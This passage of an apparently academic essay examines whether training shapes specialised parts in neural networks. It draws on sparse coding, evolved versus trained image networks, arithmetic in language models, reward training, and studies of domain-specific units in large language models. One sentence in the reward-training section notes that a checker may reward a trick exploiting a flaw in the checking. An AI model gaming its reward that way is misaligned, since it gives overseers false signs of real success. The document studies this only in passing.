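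Nearly all of them had become edge-like filters. Each covered a small part of the patch, had a particular orientation and responded to detail of a particular size, much as simple cells in V1 do.

Two further tests show that the edge filters depended on both the edges in natural scenes and the demand for sparseness. The same procedure recovered single pixels from artificial images made of a few bright pixels, and stripes from images made of a few striped patterns, so it doesn't produce edges from every kind of image. When Olshausen and Field calculated the principal directions of natural image patches, without a sparsity cost, most of the directions spread across the whole patch and didn't resemble any known cortical cell. The principal directions looked the same even for images whose edges had been scrambled into noise.

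The model gives no simple formula for the responses of V1 cells, but Cao and Yamins still count it as an explanation of V1 because it connects the cells' form to accuracy and low activity, two demands that evolution might have placed on a visual system. One can change either demand and run the model to see what would happen.

But the explanation is incomplete. The filters were rounder than real receptive fields, with an average length-to-width ratio of 1.3 compared with about 2, and Olshausen and Field did not account for cells that prefer one direction of motion. It is also debatable whether the cortex could learn this way. Olshausen and Field say their rules could run in a network using only local signals, while critics object that each connection would need information about many other cells, often distant ones. Olshausen and Field end the full title of their follow-up, *Sparse coding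 with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), with the question of whether V1 uses this strategy.

A bigger problem is that other objectives also produce edge filters. Cao and Yamins report that an early layer of a deep network trained to recognise objects predicts V1's responses considerably better than sparse coding does. They conclude that V1 is better understood as the first stage of a system that must recognise things. The resemblance between sparse coding's filters and V1's cells therefore shows that sparse coding could explain V1, but it is weak evidence that V1 evolved to be sparse.

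The model nevertheless gives a better case for functions in a network than a plain autoencoder does. In both, a unit's outgoing weights move towards whatever the reconstruction still lacks when the unit is active. In sparse coding, the penalty on activity also discourages using several units where patterns overlap and one unit would do. This is closer to the competition that Garson's theory requires than the relation between two weights that only share an error signal. But because this effect depends on the added penalty, sparse coding doesn't refute premise 3 as a claim about reconstruction loss alone.

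### Networks that draw the same picture

If many internal arrangements give the same outputs, it matters which ones training finds. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of arriving at the same outputs. One was Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A small network drew each picture by taking the position of each pixel and returning its colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and the program produced the next generation by mutating and combining the parents' networks. The networks started small and could gain units over time. Visitors had no set target and could continue from pictures that others had published.

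One lineage produced an image of a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote the skull's network as an equivalent one with ordinary layers, then trained a copy from random starting weights by gradient descent to reproduce the image. The loss was the squared error over all pixels of a 256-by-256 image, and training ran for 100,000 steps. The trained copy's skull looks the same as the original.

Because the only inputs are positions, each unit's response is also a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures are symmetrical from an early layer on, and some correspond to the eyes, nose or mouth. In the trained network, they are irregular patchworks, and symmetry appears only at the output, after 12 layers. Changing one weight in the evolved network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. Changing any weight in the trained network distorts the picture in a meaningless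 way. Kumar and colleagues found the same contrast for a butterfly and an apple. They call the trained networks' organisation "fractured" because it handles one regularity in several separate places, and "entangled" because it mixes things that should vary independently.

Given the autoencoder, the trained network might contain the same tidy features, only mixed across its units. To check, Kumar and colleagues used principal directions to look for better combinations of units. They also changed the weights in random directions, a test that doesn't depend on the choice of units. The trained network still looked disordered, while the evolved skull varied in meaningful ways.

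The comparison supports premise 3 in one respect, because networks with very different parts produced the same outputs. But Picbreeder's visitors also judged only outputs and never saw the units, so a process that scores only outputs can produce well-organised parts. The networks differed in their histories. The skull's ancestors became symmetrical between the 20th and 36th generations, long before any of them looked like a skull, and later networks built on that symmetry.

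Selection can also act on the parts indirectly. Visitors chose among mutated offspring, so a network was likely to have more descendants if small changes to it gave interesting new pictures. How a picture varies depends on how the network produces it, so selection can favour tidy parts over many generations. Natural selection can do the same for animals. Gradient descent towards a fixed picture does not test whether small changes to the network give interesting new pictures. This gives the defender of premise 3 a second difference between fitness and loss, and perhaps a better one than energy.

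Kumar and colleagues suspect that this difference depends more on having a fixed target than on whether the algorithm is evolution or gradient descent. They cite earlier work in which the same evolutionary algorithm, given a Picbreeder picture as a fixed target and no human judges, produced networks with many more units and connections than the originals.

Kumar and colleagues base their evidence on three pictures and small networks, and they present it as a reason for concern about large models, not as proof that such models have the same fault. Their task is also unusual because training covered every pixel, which left no unseen part of the skull where a network that had found the symmetry could do better. A language model constantly processes sentences it hasn't seen before, and a mechanism that works in many contexts may lower its loss faster than a separate one for each. Kumar and colleagues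 accept that more data might unify a network's parts in this way, but argue that data will always be scarce at the frontiers of knowledge.

### What changes the outcome

Later experiments suggest that the network's wiring matters as well. Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, kept the wiring of an evolved network but gave the remaining weights new random values. With suitable settings, gradient descent then produced some symmetrical units. They also repeatedly removed units that nearly duplicated others from an ordinary trained network, retraining it each time. One network shrank from 5,477 weights to 343 and became visibly more regular.

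To measure organisation, Do and colleagues changed one nonzero weight at a time and used an image-reading AI model to check whether the picture still showed, for example, a skull. The score is the proportion of weights that pass. Networks shrunk to the same size by three standard methods all scored zero, while those shrunk by removing near-duplicates scored above zero for all three pictures. The score peaked at a different number of layers for each picture. However, a weight that hardly affects the picture also passes this test, so the score measures robustness at least as much as organisation.

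One can also change the loss. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) trained a second network, an autoencoder, to reconstruct the activity inside the first. They trained the first network to do its own task while keeping that activity easy to reconstruct. With this extra term in the loss, gradient descent produced a network that drew the butterfly using visibly more regular units. Two of the researchers, Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, had also worked on the original comparison.

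Sheppard and colleagues also tested the method on division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96. An ordinary network with weight decay got at least 99% of its training problems right in under 1,000 steps, but took about 79,000 steps to do as well on problems it had not seen, while regular patterns gradually formed inside it. Adding the penalty on activity cut the number of steps needed by a factor of about 12 in the median case. The ordinary network's eventual success qualifies the skull example, because it shows that gradient descent can produce regular parts without any penalty on activity, though it may take a long time.

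Differences that the loss doesn't register can still affect what a network learns next. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, give the example of $y = |x|$, which a network can compute in either of these ways:

$$y = k\,\big[\max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)\big] \qquad\text{or}\qquad y = k_1\max(0, x) + k_2\max(0, -x)$$

With all the constants equal to 1, the two networks have identical outputs. But if further training on positive inputs alone raises the slope to 1.2, the first network's output changes for negative inputs too and stays symmetrical, while the second's changes only for positive inputs. Lehman and Stanley repeatedly trained networks towards a variation and back on part of the input range, then measured the damage to their output on the rest. Hand-built symmetrical networks and Picbreeder networks showed much less damage than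 networks trained from scratch. The advantage depended on the new pattern being compatible with the old organisation and not too far from it.

They also point out that there is often more than one well-organised solution. For example, on inputs between −1 and 1, $|x|$ is identical to one stretch of a repeating zigzag. A network organised around the zigzag might have a weight for the distance between peaks and none for the slope. Even if we knew that training had found a well-organised network, we could not tell from its outputs alone what its parts encoded.

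### Whether arithmetic is a by-product of predicting words

The same question arises about whole capacities in language models. A model trained to predict the next token may learn to add, although nobody set it that task. Training may well have favoured this ability, and if it did, the ability is not a by-product in the relevant sense, which covers only what training did not favour.

Some training text contains sums. After "36 + 59 =", a model that gives "95" a higher probability has a lower loss. Suppose that one token in a million is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add raises the probability of the right answer from 0.01 to 0.9. The loss on those tokens falls by $\ln 90 \approx 4.5$, so the average loss per token falls by only 0.0000045. Even this small reduction can train a weight that matters only for sums, because the loss on the rest of the text doesn't depend on that weight.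 If training uses weight decay, the reduction must be large enough to keep the weight from shrinking. So training can favour addition as a means to better prediction, much as natural selection may have favoured motion detection as a means to leaving offspring.

An experiment with the board game Othello is a clearer example, because every token in its data was a move, whereas sums are rare in ordinary text. Kumar and colleagues describe a model that was trained only to predict moves in valid games, but it came to encode the state of the board. The loss did not include the board state, but a model needs to track it in some way to know which moves are legal. The encoded board helps the model predict moves, as eyesight helps animals reproduce, so it should not be called a by-product.

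The case for a by-product is that the loss depends on how well the model predicts the tokens in the text, however it arrives at them. If the text contains a wrong answer, predicting that answer lowers the loss. A model can also do well on common sums without any general method. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, correctly added three pencils, two pens and four erasers in all three attempts, but gave ten as the total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese in all three. Kumar and colleagues take this as clear evidence that it used different mechanisms for different objects. But three attempts at each question are few, and a single mechanism sensitive to distracting words might have produced both results.

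Studies of the models' internal workings provide better evidence. Kumar and colleagues cite one that found that language models often do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb, each covering a limited range of numbers. In another study, Anthropic's model Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using a rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 comes to about 92. A rough total isn't precise enough to separate 95 from 94, so something else must have supplied the last digit. The Othello model also relied on narrow rules, such as one for a particular move when two particular squares were occupied.

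Kumar and colleagues suggest that the order of learning may be partly responsible. A child learns arithmetic before calculus, whereas a language model is trained on both at once. The model needs some arithmetic to predict text about calculus before its general arithmetic is any good, so it may develop a separate version for calculus. This is plausible but speculative, and the skull experiment supports it only by analogy.

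These findings don't make arithmetic a by-product, because the rules of thumb lower the loss on sums too. But researchers should be careful about which function they attribute to each component. Training may have favoured one component for estimating the size of a total and another for getting the last digit right, without favouring any component for addition in general. If the model can then add numbers longer than any in its training data, that ability is a by-product, since it never affected the loss. It would resemble human chess, which Elber-Dorozko describes as relying on abilities that evolved for other things. Language models have had difficulty with arithmetic in base 9, for example, which suggests that such abilities don't automatically extend to unfamiliar settings.

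Even when the failures disappear, it is hard to know what has changed inside the network. GPT-4 could add up chickens and ducks, but as Kumar and colleagues note, it might have acquired one general procedure for counting, or just more rules of thumb that together covered more cases.

### Training on rewards

After learning to predict text, many models go through further training in which they write answers and receive a reward for good ones. If a program checks the model's sums and rewards only correct totals, getting sums right is no longer just a means to predicting text. Repeating a mistake common in the original text would have lowered the prediction loss, but it earns no reward. A critic also cannot object that training favours only what people believe, as they could if human judges were rating truthfulness.

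This may strengthen abilities more easily than it creates them. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer, and let $z$ be the number inside the network that controls it, so that $q = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$. Training on text that contains the right answer pushes $z$ upwards in proportion to the first quantity below, while training on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise pushes it, on average, in proportion to the second:

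$$\frac{d \log q}{dz} = 1 - q, \qquad\qquad \frac{dq}{dz} = q\,(1 - q)$$

If the model is right one time in a thousand, the first push is about 0.999 and the second about 0.001. The reward has little effect until the model sometimes succeeds, because the model is rewarded only for correct answers.

On a modern history theory, this later stage could give a component a function it did not have before. Suppose a mechanism for long sums arose as a by-product of learning short ones. If the reward then covers long sums, and training preserves the mechanism's weights because it gets those sums right, doing long sums becomes its function, as can happen with a useful spandrel.

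Training with rewards still doesn't settle what a network's parts do. A program that checks only the final total gives the same reward to a general method and to a combination of rules of thumb that happens to get the total right. It may also reward a trick that exploits a flaw in the checking. A program that also checks the written working constrains more of what the model writes, but it still checks only the model's output.

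## Whether demanding tasks produce the same specialised parts in brains and networks

A loss on a network's outputs constrains its parts only loosely, but it may constrain them more when the task is hard. Cao and Yamins build an account of explanation on this idea. If only a few kinds of system can do a task, and all of them share a feature, then the task explains why any brain or network that can do it has that feature.

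Applying this to specialised parts, such as an area for faces, means defending three claims: that networks have specialised parts, that these resemble the brain's, and that the task explains them. Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A network might divide up its work quite differently from the brain, or it might resemble the brain only because its designers copied the brain.

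### Explanation by constraint

Cao and Yamins picture a landscape in which each point is one setting of a network's weights, and its height is how well the network does the task with those weights. If the landscape has a single peak and every good solution lies close to it, any system that does the task well had to have roughly the features we observe. If it has many peaks far apart, those features are mostly an accident of history. The landscape depends on the architecture (the layout that engineers fix before training) as well as on the task, so an explanation of this kind has to cite both.

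Harder tasks should have fewer solutions, which Cao and Yamins call the contravariance principle. They compare sorting photographs into 1,000 categories with telling two simple shapes apart on a plain grey background. Far more networks can do the latter, and many of them would look nothing like a visual system. Their definition of "harder" makes the principle true automatically. If $S(A)$ is the set of systems that solve task $A$, then $A$ is harder than $B$ when everything that solves $A$ also solves $B$:

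$$S(A) \subseteq S(B)$$

Cao and Yamins admit that this is a tautology, but they draw practical advice from it. Experimenters usually simplify a task until they can analyse it thoroughly. Cao and Yamins think this is a mistake for anyone who wants a model of the brain, because the simplified task allows solutions that the real one would exclude. They also recommend using networks only just large enough for the task, since spare capacity leaves more ways of doing it.

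Cao and Yamins need more than the tautology that harder tasks have fewer solutions, because a smaller set of solutions can be more varied. Suppose a network has one adjustable number. Any value from −1 to 1 solves the easy task, but only −1 and 1 solve the hard one. The average distance between two solutions picked at random is 2/3 for the easy task and 1 for the hard one. The definition also ranks two tasks only when every solution to one also solves the other. It can't rank chess against object recognition, because some systems can do each without the other. In practice, Cao and Yamins judge object recognition to be hard partly because researchers tried many things that failed. Those failures are evidence that solutions are difficult to find, not that they are alike.

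Even a hard task does not determine which hidden unit performs which function or, in a linear autoencoder, how the units mix their signals. A demanding task might therefore explain what a layer encodes without explaining what any single unit encodes. The skull networks are less of a problem for the principle, because reproducing one fixed picture is an undemanding task by this standard. A network that had to draw thousands of different skulls might have far fewer ways to do it.

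### Necessity and accident in evolution

Cao and Yamins distinguish four ways in which evolution could have met some demand.

| Scenario | Possible solutions | What evolution produced | Should a trained network resemble the brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | One, reachable by a single evolutionary path | That solution | Yes |
| Convergent | All similar | Similar solutions in distant lineages | Yes |
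| Contingent | Several, unlike one another | Only one of them | No |
| Multiple | Several, unlike one another | Several of them | No |

Swimming fins, which evolved in several lineages, are a case of convergence. The contingent scenario can look the same as the unique one, because a structure may persist in every descendant once development depends on it, even if a quite different structure would have worked. The consistent position of face areas in humans and monkeys fits either scenario.

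A trained network starts from a different place than the brain did, so if it reaches the same solution, historical accident becomes a less likely explanation. A mismatch is harder to interpret. It may mean that the task did not force the brain's solution, or that the researcher chose the wrong task or architecture. Cao and Yamins accept that brains and networks differ in their materials, energy costs and development, and that much evolutionary diversity may be due to chance. They call their approach "methodological adaptationism", which assumes for the sake of inquiry that selection for a stable function shaped the trait. If selection did not shape it, the question of why the trait exists may have no answer. Gould and Lewontin's complaint about untested stories has less force here than usual, because a researcher can change the task, retrain the network and see whether the feature disappears.

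In *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, Elber-Dorozko worries that the brain may do a task with mechanisms that evolved for something else. This would not matter if the task were constraining enough, because the contravariance principle applies to every system that can do the task, whatever it was optimised for. A brain that can do the task must therefore use one of the few solutions. Her objection thus depends on some hard tasks having several solutions, which is why she brings up chess. Cao and Yamins could answer that they expect similar solutions only from systems with similar resources, and that Deep Blue and a human player have very different resources. That answer is fair, but in giving it they would concede that a task's difficulty is not enough to ensure similar solutions without the right architecture.

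### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

Elber-Dorozko suspects that the principle owes much of its appeal to the success of network models of vision. In the best-known result, from 2014, Yamins and his colleagues compared their object-sorting network with recordings from monkeys. According to *Can neuroscientists ask the wrong questions?*, the network's highest layer predicted 48.5% of the variance in activity across 1,600 photographs at individual recording sites in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. The other models they tested predicted about half as much. Intermediate layers predicted 51.7% of the variance in V4, an intermediate visual area, while the first and last layers predicted much less there. The order of the layers matched the order of the brain areas, though the researchers had used no recordings to train the network.

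Cao and Yamins compare this with the discovery of the structure of DNA. Watson and Crick's model implied a particular pattern of spots on X-ray photographs, and a molecule with a very different structure would probably not have produced it. The same reasoning applies to any surprising fit between a model and the brain:

$$\frac{P(\text{similar}\mid\text{fit})}{P(\text{different}\mid\text{fit})} = \frac{P(\text{fit}\mid\text{similar})}{P(\text{fit}\mid\text{different})}\times\frac{P(\text{similar})}{P(\text{different})}$$

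The argument is strong only if a model that works differently from the brain would rarely fit so well. Cao and Yamins point out that untrained networks, shallower networks, layers matched to the wrong area and even neurons from other parts of the brain all predicted the recordings less well. These controls show that the fit wasn't easy to get, but they don't cover networks trained on other demanding tasks. Elber-Dorozko mentions proposals that the visual system evolved for something other than accurate classification, and a network trained for one of those other purposes might fit just as well.

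She also warns that a standard correlation test can show only that a model is not completely unrelated to the activity, so with enough data almost any model of the capacity will pass. This is a good reason to ignore statistical significance alone, though Yamins and his colleagues reported much more than that.

Their result is about whole layers, not specialised parts. They predicted each recording site from a weighted sum of many units, and a weighted sum can undo an invertible mixing of those units. Two networks could therefore fit the brain equally well even if only one had units that resembled single neurons. The predictions also left about half the variance unexplained, but *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* notes that someone can think such networks explain vision and still accept that the explanation is incomplete.

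The network was also only partly independent of neuroscience. Cao and Yamins stress that the most predictive models came from computer vision researchers who wanted to win image-recognition contests and knew little about the brain, but they grant that these researchers built on designs that neuroscience had inspired decades earlier.

### Specialised units in language models

Early evidence that training can produce specialised parts came from networks trained on several tasks. In 2019, Yang and colleagues found that simple recurrent networks, which feed their activity back into themselves at each time step, formed groups of units that were each engaged in only one task. In 2022, Dobs and colleagues trained image networks to recognise both faces and objects, and the networks divided into two subnetworks. In both studies, however, the researchers chose the tasks and taught each one explicitly.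 A language model is first trained only to predict the next token, so any division among its units would be more surprising.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, looked for such a division. They wanted to know which features of the brain matter for intelligence and which are accidents. Differences between people can sometimes answer this. For example, some people who lose one half of the brain early in life develop close to normally, so two hemispheres can't be essential. But specialisation can't be tested this way, because virtually everyone has separate brain networks for language, formal reasoning such as mathematics, the physical behaviour of objects, and other people's thoughts and feelings.

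Han and colleagues assembled 46 tasks in these four domains: eight for language, 20 for formal reasoning, nine for physical reasoning and nine for social reasoning. They tested six models that had been further trained to follow instructions and had between 24 and 123 billion parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers). Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. For instance, the model had to complete "86 + 15 =" and "86 + 16 =", or say how Ali felt after winning a competition and after losing one.

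To estimate how much a unit mattered for a task, they used a method called attribution patching. For each pair of prompts, they calculated

$$\text{attribution}_i = \big(z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of unit $i$ and $m$ measures the model's preference for the correct answer over the alternative one. A unit scores highly only if its activity differs between the two prompts and the answer is sensitive to that activity. The formula approximates what would happen if one replaced the unit's activity with its value on the other prompt. For each task, Han and colleagues kept the 0.1% of units with the highest positive scores, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 units depending on the model.

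They then measured the overlap between these sets by dividing the number of units that two tasks shared by the number that appeared in either set. The overlap averaged 12.9% for tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for tasks in different domains. Random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains shared about 60 times as many units as expected by chance. An overlap of 12.9% means that two tasks in the same domain had only about 23% of their top units in common.

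Because attribution patching is an approximation, Han and colleagues also intervened directly. They took the top units for one task, ran the model on another task, and gave those units the activity they would have had on the other prompt of the pair. Across all 2,070 combinations, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the tasks came from the same domain and 2.5 points when they came from different domains.

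Formal reasoning contributes heavily to the larger figure because its 20 tasks account for 380 of the 580 combinations within a domain. The results were uneven across domains.

| Domain of the altered units | Fall in accuracy on other tasks in that domain (points) | Fall in accuracy on tasks in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
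| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The average fall within a domain is about 19 points when the four domains are weighted equally. The difference for social reasoning was in the expected direction but not statistically significant. The case for a separate set of social units is therefore much weaker than the case for language, even though the social tasks shared significantly more units with one another than with other tasks.

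The results also depend on the 0.1% threshold. When Han and colleagues kept the top 5% of units instead, the overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. They note that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance alone would give only about 2.6% at that threshold. They repeated the intervention with the top 5% in only one model, where accuracy fell by 43.0 points within a domain and by about 16.6 points in other domains. Specialisation seems to be strongest in a small number of very important units and weaker in the many units ranked below them.

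### Whether the prompts produced the pattern

The social prompts all mention people and feelings, and the physical ones mention objects and materials, so units that only respond to subject matter might produce the same grouping. To test this, Han and colleagues measured the similarity of the prompts in four ways, from counting shared words to using a network trained to judge whether sentences mean similar things. They used each measure to sort the tasks into four groups, then scored how well the groups matched the four domains, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for chance. The groups based on shared units scored 0.78, while the best score from the similarity measures was 0.39.

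Belonging to the same domain also predicted how many units two tasks shared after the researchers controlled for similarity. The effect was smallest with the sentence network, the only one of the four measures that takes whole sentences into account, so a better measure of meaning might shrink it further. Seven of the nine physical tasks also use the same template of two worked examples followed by a new case, which may account for some of the overlap between them.

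Han and colleagues ran the same analysis on GPT-2, a much smaller model with 124 million parameters. It gave the right answer to both prompts in 77% of the language pairs but in only 3% to 9% of the reasoning pairs, where guessing would have achieved 25%. It did worse than guessing on the reasoning pairs because it tended to give the same answer to both prompts. Its units were weakly grouped by domain, and this grouping mostly disappeared when the researchers left out the language tasks.

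This comparison makes it unlikely that the prompts alone produced the pattern in the larger models. Han and colleagues also conclude that the organisation depends on being able to do the tasks. That is harder to show with GPT-2, which differs from the other models in size, age and training as well as in ability. A model that can't do a task may also have no mechanism for it. A better test would be to follow one large model through training and see whether the grouping appears along with the ability.

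### Circuits that overlap very little

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, had reached a more mixed conclusion. They compared tasks that test the form of language, such as agreement between subject and verb, with tasks that use language for something else, such as recalling a country's capital or keeping track of which object is in which box. They used five tasks of each kind, plus a reversed version of the capitals task, and tested five models with two to eight billion parameters.

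Hanna and colleagues doubt that a unit's responses are enough to identify its role, so they looked for circuits. They treated the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and layers of units, joined by edges that carry signals from earlier nodes to later ones. They estimated the importance of each edge and kept adding the most important ones until the circuit was at least 85% faithful. Faithfulness is

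$$F = \frac{m_C - m_\emptyset}{m - m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the whole model's score on the task, $m_\emptyset$ is its score when all the activity comes from a misleading prompt, and $m_C$ is its score when only the circuit carries the correct signals.

The median overlap between circuits was 15% for two tasks about the form of language, and 11% for a task about form and one of the others. If the models had a single region for form, the circuits for those tasks should have overlapped heavily with one another and hardly at all with the rest. The other tasks' use of language doesn't explain this result, because simple sums and a task of repeating random tokens gave similar results. The largest overlap, 43%, was between naming a country's capital and naming the country that a capital belongs to.

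Hanna and colleagues found a clearer division when they ran each circuit on the other tasks. A circuit for one task about form had a median faithfulness of 0.11 on another such task, while the medians for circuits run on the other kind of task were 0.01 and 0.05. When the researchers grouped the tasks by which circuits could perform them, all five tasks about form fell into the same group. The separation was clearer still when they built the circuits from whole nodes or single units instead of edges. But the absolute scores were low, so most circuits could do very little of another task, even a related one.

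Overlap and faithfulness can give different results because overlap counts every edge equally. Suppose two circuits have 100 edges each and share ten. Their overlap is only about 5%, but if those ten edges account for most of each circuit's performance, each circuit may be able to perform much of the other's task. Hanna and colleagues therefore regard faithfulness on other tasks as a valid measure of similarity in its own right.

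### How far the methods explain the disagreement

The two studies differ in how much grammatical tasks share with all other tasks, which was 1.0% in one study and 11% in the other. They broadly agree on how much grammatical tasks share with each other. Han and colleagues' language tasks shared 9.9% of their top units, compared with 15% in Hanna and colleagues' study.

Much of this probably arises because the studies selected components differently. Han and colleagues kept only the most important 0.1% of units, whereas a circuit has to include enough of the model to do nearly the whole task, from the first token to the answer. When Han and colleagues widened their selection to 5%, they got 14.1% and 10.2%, close to Hanna and colleagues' 15% and 11%. The match may be partly coincidental, since one study counted units and the other counted edges, and they divided the tasks differently.

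Hanna and colleagues found a core of general-purpose machinery that every task needs, consisting mostly of connections between layers of ordinary units throughout the model. This core accounts for little of the extra overlap, since removing it from every circuit lowered the median overlap only from 11% to 10%. Most of the overlap must therefore involve components that some tasks share and others don't.

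Several other differences could matter:

- Han and colleagues measured units only at the last token of the prompt. In "The keys on the table", a unit that is active only at "keys", as the plural detectors in Pythia-1b are, would not count.
- They also kept only units that favour the right answer, while Hanna and colleagues included components that work against it.
- Circuits can differ in size, which limits their overlap. The smallest contained 0.71% of the model's edges on average and one of the largest contained 3.00%, so those two could overlap by at most about 24%.
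- Hanna and colleagues put all the tasks that weren't about form into one group. If different kinds of reasoning use different units, as Han and colleagues report, this group should not have been expected to hold together.

Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with single units and still found little overlap between tasks of any kind. This conflicts less with Han and colleagues' findings than it seems to, because Hanna and colleagues' "neurons" were coordinates of the output of attention heads and layers, while Han and colleagues examined hidden units. Hanna and colleagues' single-unit circuits were also closer in size to their earlier whole-node circuits, which included about a quarter of the model.

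Hanna and colleagues also used smaller models that had not been trained on instructions. Applying both methods to the same tasks in the same models, with a range of thresholds, would show which of these differences matter most.

The studies largely agree on what components do, as opposed to which components they list. Han and colleagues altered a few units and found that the damage stayed mostly within a domain. When Hanna and colleagues kept only a circuit, the performance that survived was mostly on tasks of the same kind. Language models therefore have some specialisation, but it is a matter of degree.

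### How closely it resembles the brain's

Han and colleagues' result of 0.78 is good evidence that the brain's four domains are a reasonable way to sort the tasks, but it does not show that a language model has four kinds of specialised part. They set the sorting program to produce four groups because neuroscientists recognise four networks. Three or seven groups might have fitted the overlaps better.

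They also assigned the 46 tasks to domains by reasoning, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured how people's brains respond to many of them. If some of these tasks engage a different brain network than assumed, the resemblance is weaker than it now appears.

According to the account that Hanna and colleagues test, the brain's language network responds about equally to grammar and to the meanings of words, without separate regions for each. They found no such undivided region in their models when they measured overlap. The comparison is uncertain, partly because some neuroscientists reject this account of the brain, as Hanna and colleagues note.

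In Han and colleagues' models, the specialised units for each of the four domains are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, though those for language also appear in early ones. In the brain, the four networks occupy different stretches of cortex. This difference may not matter to someone interested only in which tasks use the same parts, but it means the models offer little to compare with the consistent locations that neuroscientists find so striking.

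The models are not a fully independent case, either. They learned from text written by people whose brains have these four networks, and textbooks, computer code and novels already separate some of the domains. If the division comes from the way people organise what they write, the models learned it from people more than they developed it independently.

### Energy and interference

Neuroscientists have proposed that the brain specialises to save energy, by using only a small fraction of its cells for any one task. Evidence from brains alone can't easily separate the effect of needing to save energy from the effect of the tasks' demands, because every brain faces both. Han and colleagues point out that a language model's loss doesn't penalise activity, and infer that specialisation can arise without a need to save energy.

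The inference is sound if "specialisation" means that different units matter for different tasks. One system that specialises without an energy constraint is enough to show that the constraint isn't necessary in general. But energy may still be the main reason brains specialise, just as lightning may have started a particular fire even though matches also start fires. Han and colleagues leave this open.

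Their measurements also provide little information about how many units are active, because a unit that is highly active on every prompt scores zero if its activity is the same for both members of each pair. A model could therefore have separate sets of important units while nearly all its units were active all the time. Such a model would have the kind of specialisation Han and colleagues found, but the same arrangement would not save a brain any energy.

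They propose interference as the cause instead. The end of a detective novel may call for deduction, a grasp of motives and some physics all at once, and these could disrupt one another if they used the same units. Learning could suffer too, because a change that improves one skill may damage another. For a small step of gradient descent on task 1, the change in the loss on task 2 is approximately

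$$\Delta L_2 \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_1\cdot\nabla L_2$$

where $\nabla L_1$ and $\nabla L_2$ list how each loss changes with each weight. If the tasks depend on entirely different weights, the product is zero and learning one doesn't affect the other. If they share weights that they need to change in opposite directions, the product is negative and the loss on task 2 rises. When both need the same change, sharing helps. This would explain why different kinds of arithmetic share units while arithmetic and grammar mostly don't.

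The hypothesis is plausible, but Han and colleagues don't test it. Each of their tasks is meant to draw mainly on one kind of reasoning, so none of them shows what happens when several compete. They also compared finished models without varying how much the domains interfered during training. One could train some small models on texts that keep two subjects apart and others on texts that mix them, then check whether they specialise differently. So far, the results show that specialisation can arise without pressure to save energy, but not that the demands of the task produced it.

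### The warning from grid cells

Research on navigation shows why researchers need to vary a network's training before concluding that a task requires particular specialised parts. As a rat moves around, each grid cell in its entorhinal cortex, an area next to the hippocampus, becomes active at many evenly spaced points that form a triangular grid. In 2018, Cueva and Wei, and separately Banino and colleagues, reported that recurrent networks trained on navigation had developed grid-like units. These results did not establish that every system that tracks its position from its own movements needs such units, because the units may have depended on other details of the training.

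Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this conclusion in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained thousands of networks to track position, varying the architecture, the training settings and the format in which the network had to report its position. Most of the networks learned the task, but few developed grid-like units. Whether a network developed them depended on choices that had little to do with navigation, especially the format of the reported position.

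In several of the successful models, the network had to reproduce the activity of simulated place cells, each of which marks one spot in the room. Suppose each target is a bump of width $\sigma$ minus a broader bump of width $2\sigma$, so that the cell is active at its spot and suppressed in a ring around it. The strength of this target at spatial frequency $k$ is

$$T(k) = e^{-\sigma^2k^2/2} - e^{-2\sigma^2k^2}$$

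which is zero at $k = 0$ and greatest at $k \approx 0.96/\sigma$. The corresponding wavelength is about $6.5\sigma$. A network that learns the strongest patterns in its targets, as a linear autoencoder does, will therefore favour waves of this length, and three such waves at angles of 60 degrees add up to a triangular grid. Without the broader bump, the strength is greatest at $k = 0$ and no spacing stands out. So the modeller who picks the shape and width of the target has largely picked the grid as well. Schaeffer and colleagues objected that real place cells don't have this shape.

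Sorscher and colleagues, including Yamins, replied the same year in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators*. They argued that their earlier theory had already explained why tracking position is not enough to produce grid cells, and which training targets would. In their view, the theory predicted the failures that Schaeffer and colleagues reported, so those failures did not show that the successes were arbitrary.

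This is a good defence of the theory as an account of the networks. It doesn't support the simpler claim that navigation explains grid cells, since both sides accept that a network can learn to track its position without them. An explanation of the brain's grid cells would need an independent reason for the extra conditions. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues tried to supply one. They trained networks without simulated place cells as targets, using an objective that rewarded properties that make a code for position efficient, and reported that the networks developed grids with several spacings, as animals do. Constraints may therefore explain grid cells, but the important ones would concern how the brain encodes position, not just the need to track it.

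Han and colleagues' evidence is stronger than the early grid-cell results in one respect, because they found the same pattern in six models from four families. But all six are large models of the same general design that learned to predict human text. Nobody has trained thousands of such models with different objectives, which would be too expensive. GPT-2 is small enough to train many times, but it failed most of the reasoning tasks. A comparable test would need models that are small enough to train repeatedly but reason well enough to have abilities that could be divided among specialised parts.

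## Finding specialised units by their responses

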